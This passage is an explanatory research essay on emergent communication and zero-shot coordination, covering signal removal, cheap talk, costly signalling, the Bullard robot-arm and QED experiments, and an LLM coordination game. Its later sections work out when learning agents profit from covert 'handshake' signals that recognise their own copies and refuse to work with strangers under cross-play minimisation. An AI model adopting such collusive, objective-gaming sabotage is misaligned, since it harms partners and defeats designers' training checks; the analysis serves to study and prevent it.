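Agents may still find a channel that its designer overlooked. The booths were hard to find because both agents had to be in the right place before either could learn anything. But a detour is visible from the first game, and cross-play minimisation rewards agents for using any difference it reveals.

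The measure might be more useful to the designer, who could use the game's simulator to calculate I in many situations and look for places where one agent's choices affect what the other sees. In the lamp game, a player choosing evenly among four colours gives 2 bits per step. If the designer removes the lamps but leaves Work and Idle visible, an even choice between them still gives 1 bit. The measure doesn't distinguish signals from movements that the task needs, so the designer would still have to decide what to remove. A calculation that looks only one step ahead would also miss a plate that the partner finds ten seconds later.

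### What removal gives up

Players lose nothing when the lamps are removed from the original lamp game. In the variant where only one player knows whether Work or Idle earns the point, a designer has to choose between better teamwork among familiar partners and less severe failures among strangers. Removing the lamps there cuts a practised team's average score from 10 to 5, but it also prevents strangers with opposite colour codes from scoring 0.

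Free messages can also help when everyone knows the facts but isn't sure what the others will do. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), people could exchange nonbinding messages before they played. In one type of game, one equilibrium was better for the players, but one strategy was less risky. Players reached the better equilibrium when both could send a message, but not always when only one could. In a second type, which included a cooperative strategy, one-way messages made the better equilibrium more common, but two-way messages didn't always reduce coordination failures.

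One-way messages also worked best in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, an experiment by the same four economists. Players in this game want to match but disagree about which match is better. Letting both players announce their plans led to more conflict than one-way messages did, but it still helped compared with no messages. Three rounds of these two-way messages helped more than one.

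The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may not be evidence that a player will do so. Suppose two players each get 9 if both take a risk and 7 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Taking the risk is the better choice only if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to do the same, so a credible promise would be valuable. But a player who intends to play safe also wants the partner to take the risk, because that raises the player's own payoff from 7 to 8. Players would therefore make the promise whether or not they meant to keep it, so hearing it shouldn't change the partner's mind.

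Farrell and Rabin thought this argument was strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Experiments mostly support them, since communication tends to improve coordination in such games. Timing may matter, since people coordinated well when the sender chose a message before an action, and seemed to behave differently when the sender chose the action first.

Aumann's objection is much weaker when the players share one reward. If each player in the example received the average of the two payoffs, a player who intended to play safe would get 4 if the partner took the risk and 7 if the partner also played safe, so that player would have no reason to make a false promise. The agents would still have to agree on what the messages mean, as people already do when they read a message about a planned action.

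Agents that train together may have less use for such promises. Lowe and colleagues found that when the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, their agents never learned to communicate, because they could adapt to each other's actions directly. Agents meeting for the first time haven't had that practice, so they would lose the most without a way to announce a plan.

A designer could compromise by giving only one player a lamp. In the lamp game, an agent like B could then recognise a stranger only when it sits in the seat without the lamp. If the players can't see each other's choices or the score, it has no reason to refuse in the other seat, so its average score with A rises from 0 to 5. That score is still low enough for cross-play minimisation to select this agent over a copy of A.

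## Giving signals unequal costs

When designers can't remove an unnecessary signal, Sarkar and colleagues suggest that they "add nonuniform cost to communication", meaning a cost that differs from signal to signal and that every agent knows. Such costs could lead separately trained agents to the same code, make handshakes not worth using, or give senders a reason to be honest. Each effect requires a different kind or size of cost, so an experiment on one effect provides little evidence about the others.

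The best-known theories of costly signals are about honesty. In a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, employers can't see which workers are productive, but productive workers find education easier. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, and a course costs the productive worker 0.75 and the unproductive one 1.5. If employers pay 2 to people who took the course and 1 to everyone else, a productive worker ends up with 1.25 by taking it and 1 by skipping it, while an unproductive worker ends up with 0.5 by taking it and 1 by skipping it. Only productive workers gain from the course, so taking it shows that a worker is productive. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that costly animal displays can be honest for a similar reason, because they are a greater burden for weak animals. In both accounts the same signal costs some senders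 more than others. Agents that share one reward have no motive to mislead each other, so they don't need costs that differ between senders to keep their signals honest.

### Cheap signals for common meanings

In Lewis's signalling game, three states and three symbols allow six perfect codes, and agents that haven't agreed on a code beforehand have no way to ensure they choose the same one. Giving the symbols unequal costs can break the tie. Suppose the states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the symbols cost the team 1, 2 and 4. All six codes still identify the state every time, but their average costs are no longer all equal.

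| Symbol cost for the state with probability 0.5 | Symbol cost for the state with probability 0.3 | Symbol cost for the state with probability 0.2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |

The cheapest code gives the cheapest symbol to the most common state, and so on down the list. This holds for any number of states. Suppose a code uses a symbol with a high price h for a state with probability p, and one with a low price l for a rarer state with probability q. Swapping the two symbols saves

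(ph + ql) − (pl + qh) = (p − q)(h − l)

This is positive whenever p is greater than q and h is greater than l, so the cost of any code that breaks the rule can be reduced. If no two states are equally likely and no two symbols cost the same, there is exactly one best code, which two strangers can each work out without sharing any labels.

The rule works only if the symbols have unequal costs and the states are not equally likely. If every symbol costs 2, all six codes cost 2. If the symbols' costs differ but the states are equally likely, all six codes cost 2.33 on average. In either case, strangers must again choose a code at random.

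The signal costs can be small. Dividing them all by 100 doesn't change which code costs least, but it also makes the saving that a learning program has to detect 100 times smaller. If the costs are too large, the team can do better by giving up some accuracy. The rarest state's symbol costs 3 more than the lowest-cost symbol, so if a right answer is worth less than 3, the team does better to use the lowest-cost symbol for the rarest state too, even though the receiver will then get that state wrong.

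### A robot arm that pays to move

Bullard and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 with simulated robot arms. Each arm had four joints and could communicate only by moving. The sender received one of up to ten meanings, such as "yes" or "come here", and moved for five time steps while the receiver watched and guessed the meaning. Training penalised wrong guesses and the energy the arm used, measured by the torque on its joints.

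The meanings followed a Zipf distribution, which is common in human language. The second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With five meanings, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09. The best code should therefore use the movement that takes the least energy for the most common meaning.

The researchers first tested the principle in a simpler game with five meanings and ten actions, each with its own cost. Five pairs trained with the costs and five without, and both groups scored 0.97 with their own partners. With strangers, the pairs trained without costs scored 0.15 and those trained with them scored 0.58. A receiver that always guessed the most common meaning would have scored 0.44, so the costs helped, but the results varied widely between pairs.

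The arms were harder to train. With ten meanings, agents learned to communicate with their own partners, though more slowly when using energy was penalized. None could immediately understand an agent they hadn't trained with. Bullard and colleagues then trained a new receiver, which they call an external observer, on the movements of eight of the ten senders in each population and tested it on the other two. This test is easier than pairing two trained agents that have never interacted, because the observer had already practised with senders trained in the same way.

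The table gives its accuracy when it saw the whole movement and when it saw only the amount of energy used. The senders here had trained with receivers that saw the whole movement.

| Number of meanings | Always guessing the most common | Observer sees the movement | Observer sees only the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

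The senders had evidently begun to arrange their movements by energy, but the observer seldom discovered this on its own. It did much better when the researchers reduced each movement to its energy. That gave the observer a lot of help, because strangers would have to work out for themselves that energy carries the meaning.

Bullard and colleagues also taught the senders to save energy before they learned to communicate. With ten meanings, the observer's accuracy rose to 0.56 when it used the full movement and fell from 0.61 to 0.56 when it used energy alone. The paper's introduction attributes the 0.61 to the early energy training, but its results list that figure for senders without it.

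The swap formula helps explain why the arms rarely found the ideal order. For the same difference in energy, correctly ordering the two most common of five meanings saves ten times as much as correctly ordering the two rarest, because the common pair differ in probability by about 0.22 and the rare pair by about 0.02. During training the most common meaning nearly always kept the lowest energy, while the rarer ones repeatedly changed places. A code with the rare meanings in the wrong order loses almost nothing with a familiar partner, but a stranger who has them in the right order will misread both.

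### Several signals at the same price

Real movements often have equal costs. An arm can swing left or right with the same effort, so costs still leave some signals tied. Bullard and colleagues included a case like this in their simpler game, with 17 actions. One action had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with the same cost for every action in a group. Pairs trained with these costs scored 0.35 with partners they hadn't trained with, below the 0.44 from always guessing the most common meaning.

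Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, returned to this game. A short calculation shows why self-play struggles with it. The cheapest code for five meanings uses the single cheapest action for the most common meaning and the four actions in the next group for the rest. There are 24 ways to assign those four. Two strangers who both use codes of this kind always agree on the most common meaning and agree on each of the others one time in four, so they score about

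0.44 + 0.56 × 1/4 = 0.58

Agents could do better by treating all four actions at the same energy level as one signal and using one level for each meaning. This code uses more energy than the most efficient one. If the five levels were 1 to 5 units, it would use 2.19 units on average instead of 1.56. But strangers can share it because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice among actions that use the same energy.

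Other-Play, which trains agents against relabelled copies of their partners, finds the shareable code if a developer tells it which actions are interchangeable. Quasi-Equivalence Discovery (QED) is meant to find them without being told. It relies on the fact that relabelling interchangeable actions in an optimal policy gives another optimal policy. If separate training runs end in policies that differ only by a relabelling, the relabelling is probably a symmetry of the game. QED works as follows:

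1. Train several pairs independently, at first without any relabellings.
2. For every two pairs, search for a relabelling of observations and actions that makes one pair behave like the other, and keep it if the match is close enough.
3. Train a new set of pairs with Other-Play, using the relabellings found so far.
4. Repeat until the pairs score about as well with strangers as with their own partners.

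Ten pairs trained with each method gave these average scores:

| Training method | Ten prices: own partner | Ten prices: strangers | Shared prices: own partner | Shared prices: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, keeping only the best tenth of policies | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play, told which actions are interchangeable | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
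| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When every action has a different cost, only one code is best, so discarding the lower-scoring runs is enough to coordinate with strangers. When some actions have the same cost, the best self-play runs score 0.57 with strangers, almost exactly as calculated. QED matches Other-Play without being given the symmetries, and is only slightly less accurate with familiar partners.

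The clearest evidence for the pricing rule comes from an experiment that removed one inequality at a time. All scores are for QED with strangers in the game with shared prices.

| | Meanings equally common | Meanings follow a Zipf distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Free signals | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Priced signals | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Neither signal costs nor unequal meaning frequencies helped on their own. The score of 0.27 is lower than the score from always guessing the most common meaning because Bullard and colleagues measured the probability that the receiver assigned to the right answer. A receiver that learned nothing from the signal and assigned each meaning a probability equal to its frequency would score about 0.28.

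The game is very small, with five meanings and one action per message, and the networks have no hidden layers. QED also depends on finding nearly optimal policies. Bullard and colleagues warn that poor policies can lead QED to treat actions as interchangeable when they aren't, and agents trained on that mistake may fail completely with unfamiliar partners.

### A free signal next to an expensive one

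Agents may avoid a signal that carries a penalty if they also have a free one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game called Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off for free, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner, Bob, can see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can name the animal, which earns the team 10 points if he is right and loses it 10 if he is wrong, or he can quit and earn half a point.

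If Alice and Bob share a code for the light, they earn 10. If strangers are equally likely to use either code and Bob always guesses, they average 0. Removing the wall guarantees 5, which is better for strangers.

Many of the models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally meant dog. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%, and it instead turned the light on whichever animal it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the wall in the original game. More capable models weren't reliably better. Higher reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

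Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short written rule against arbitrary conventions, including signalling codes when another code would work just as well. With the rule, agents built on different models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. In other games, where agents had time to develop a code during play, the same rule made them too cautious to try.

Cat & Dog doesn't test signals with unequal costs, because both settings of the light are free and removing the wall shows Bob the animal itself. It does show that agents may prefer an ambiguous free signal to a clear but costly one. A designer who adds costs to some signals but overlooks a free channel could therefore get the same arbitrary codes. In theory, a small cost for turning the light on would remove the ambiguity if one animal were more common. If dogs appeared 60% of the time, using "on" for cat would cost less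 on average than using it for dog.

Other recent work helps agents trained separately coordinate through something they can all see, without giving signals unequal costs. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), agents communicate by sketching. Separately trained groups understand each other better when the groups are larger, because larger groups produce sketches that look more like the objects. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to attend to the same prominent objects.

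### Pricing the lamps

The experiments in the two Bullard papers show that unequal signal costs can help willing partners find a common code. None of the agents had anything to gain from a stranger's failure. Sarkar and colleagues cite the 2020 paper to support a different use of these costs, against handshakes, but report no experiment of their own with them. The lamp game shows how far the two uses differ. Its numbers are again calculations, not results from trained agents.

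Players can now leave their lamps dark without penalty, but each lit lamp lowers the team's score by c points per step, whatever its colour. Players see each other's lamps, but not each other's choices or the score. An honest agent doesn't need a lit lamp, so policy A now keeps its lamp dark and always works. It still earns 10 with a copy of itself. The cross-play weight α is 1, and β is the weight on mixed-play.

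Even a penalty of 0.01 for lighting the lamp is enough to settle a convention, because it gives every honest agent a reason to keep its lamp off. But it does almost nothing to stop a handshake. An agent that lights its lamp at every step, and works only if its partner's lamp is lit, earns 9.8 with a copy of itself and −0.1 with A.

The small penalty for showing a colour even makes strangers easier for policy B to recognise. Without it, honest agents showed random colours, and policy B sometimes mistook them for its own kind. With the penalty they stay dark, so policy B never makes that mistake.

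A higher price can make constant checking unprofitable. At price c, the agent that lights its lamp at every step earns 10 − 20c in self-play, because both lamps are lit, and −10c with A. In mixed-play it averages 4.5 − 9c. Its loss is therefore

−10 + 10c − 4.5β + 9βc

A copy of A has a loss of −4.5β, so the handshake has a lower loss only if c is below 10/(10 + 9β), which is about 0.53 when β is 1 and 0.18 when β is 5. Lighting the lamp lowers the agent's score in self-play, but it also lowers the score with A, which the training objective rewards. That reward offsets half of the self-play reduction, so the threshold is higher than it would be without the offset.

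The agent can reduce its signaling costs by checking less often. Suppose it lights its lamp only at steps 1 and 6, and refuses to work until the next check if its partner's lamp is dark. It then earns 10 − 4c in self-play, −2c with A and 3 − c in mixed-play. This is worthwhile if c is below (10 − 1.5β)/(2 + β), or about 0.36 when β is 5, which is twice the threshold for constant checking.

Checking only once, at step 1, loses even fewer points. But two copies that refuse for the rest of the game after seeing a dark lamp average only 1.125 points in mixed-play, the same as policy C, which used idling at step 1 as its handshake. A single check is worthwhile only if c is below 10 − 3.375β, and it is never worthwhile once β exceeds about 2.96.

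A single check can survive at higher weights if the agent holds a shorter grudge. Suppose it refuses for only m steps, starting with step 1, and then works with anyone. It takes m points from a stranger and loses 0.0375m(m − 1) points in mixed-play, so the handshake pays if

c < m − 0.0375βm(m − 1)

The table gives the highest price at which each kind of sabotage is still worthwhile. When β is 5, refusing for three steps is worthwhile at any price below about 1.88. Refusing for one step is worthwhile at any price below 1, however large β is, because step 1 is never in the part of mixed-play that counts.

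| Lamp lit at | Refusal after a dark lamp | Points A loses to refusals | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | that step | 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Steps 1 and 6 | until the next check | 10 | 5 | 2.83 | 0.36 |
| Step 1 | rest of the game | 10 | 10 | 6.63 | never pays |
| Step 1 | three steps | 3 | 3 | 2.78 | 1.88 |
| Step 1 | one step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A price makes frequent checks expensive, and mixed-play makes a long refusal after a single check risky. Without mixed-play, a lit lamp would have to cost 10 points, as much as the whole game is worth, to stop an agent from checking once and refusing until the end. Mixed-play alone can't stop constant checking, whatever its weight. With β at 5, a price of 0.4 is enough to rule out every agent in the table that refuses A for the whole game, but agents still gain from shorter refusals.

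With the weights Sarkar and colleagues suggest for most games (α = 0.5 and β = 1), constant checking is worthwhile only up to a signal cost of about 0.21, while a single check followed by seven steps of refusal is worthwhile up to about 1.28.

### What a price does to useful messages

Making a lamp cost more than a point does little harm in a game where nobody needs lamps, but it matters in the variant where only one player knows whether Work or Idle earns the point. Suppose Work is right on 70% of steps. Without a message, the uninformed player should always choose Work, and the team averages 7 points.

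If lighting a lamp is free, separately trained agents may use opposite codes for "lit" and "dark", and random pairs average 5. Any small cost c for lighting a lamp solves this. Using "lit" for Idle costs 3c per game and using it for Work costs 7c, so the agents should choose "lit" for Idle. They then earn 10 − 3c, or 9.4 when c is 0.2.

Each lit lamp earns the team one extra point, so once the price exceeds 1 the informed player does better by leaving the lamps unlit. A small price is enough to determine the code, but the original lamp game needed a price of about 1.9 to rule out every refusal in the table when β is 5. If the threshold is similar in this variant, a designer can't stop all the sabotage without also stopping the useful messages. A price of 0.4 would be a compromise. It would keep most of the benefit of communication, leaving 8.8 points, but allow some short refusals.

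A high signal cost can also move the handshake from the lamps to another action. Suppose the players in the original lamp game can see each other's choices after each step. An agent could idle at step 1 and refuse to work for the next two steps if its partner didn't idle too. With α at 1 and β at 5, its loss is 0.875 lower than that of a copy of A. The best single lamp check has an advantage of 1.875 − c, so idling becomes the better way to recognise a stranger once lighting a lamp costs more than 1 point. Raising the lamp cost further doesn't reduce the advantage of idling.

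### Agreeing on the prices

Unequal costs help strangers choose the same code only if they rank the signals in the same order. Suppose two developers agree that symbol A costs 1, but one measures B at 2 and C at 2.1, while the other measures B at 2.1 and C at 2. If the three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their agents will use opposite symbols for the two rarer states and understand each other only half the time. A much larger error would be harmless if it left the order unchanged. The developers must also rank the states' probabilities in the same order, because their agents will also swap symbols if they disagree about which state is rarer.

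Most research on zero-shot coordination assumes that every agent knows the exact game, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is rarely true outside games. Its example is rescue robots from different manufacturers, each with its own sensors and its own view of the disaster area. The paper proposes training agents on many versions of a problem and giving each agent a slightly inaccurate copy of the current version. An agent can then learn to allow for differences between its copy and its partner's. Applied to signal costs, this might teach agents not to rely on two signals whose costs are too close to rank with confidence. The method still requires every agent to know how large the errors tend to be.

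The source of a signal's cost also matters. Bullard and colleagues distinguish the energy that any physical agent has to spend from penalties that a developer adds to improve training. A private penalty can't help strangers agree, because other developers may have chosen a different one. Any penalty for using lamps therefore has to be part of the game's own reward, so that everyone trains with it. Nobody has to invent energy use, but it can differ between agents. If one agent has a heavy arm and the other a light one, the order of movements from least to most energy may differ between them, and then each would read the other's lowest-energy gesture as a rarer message.
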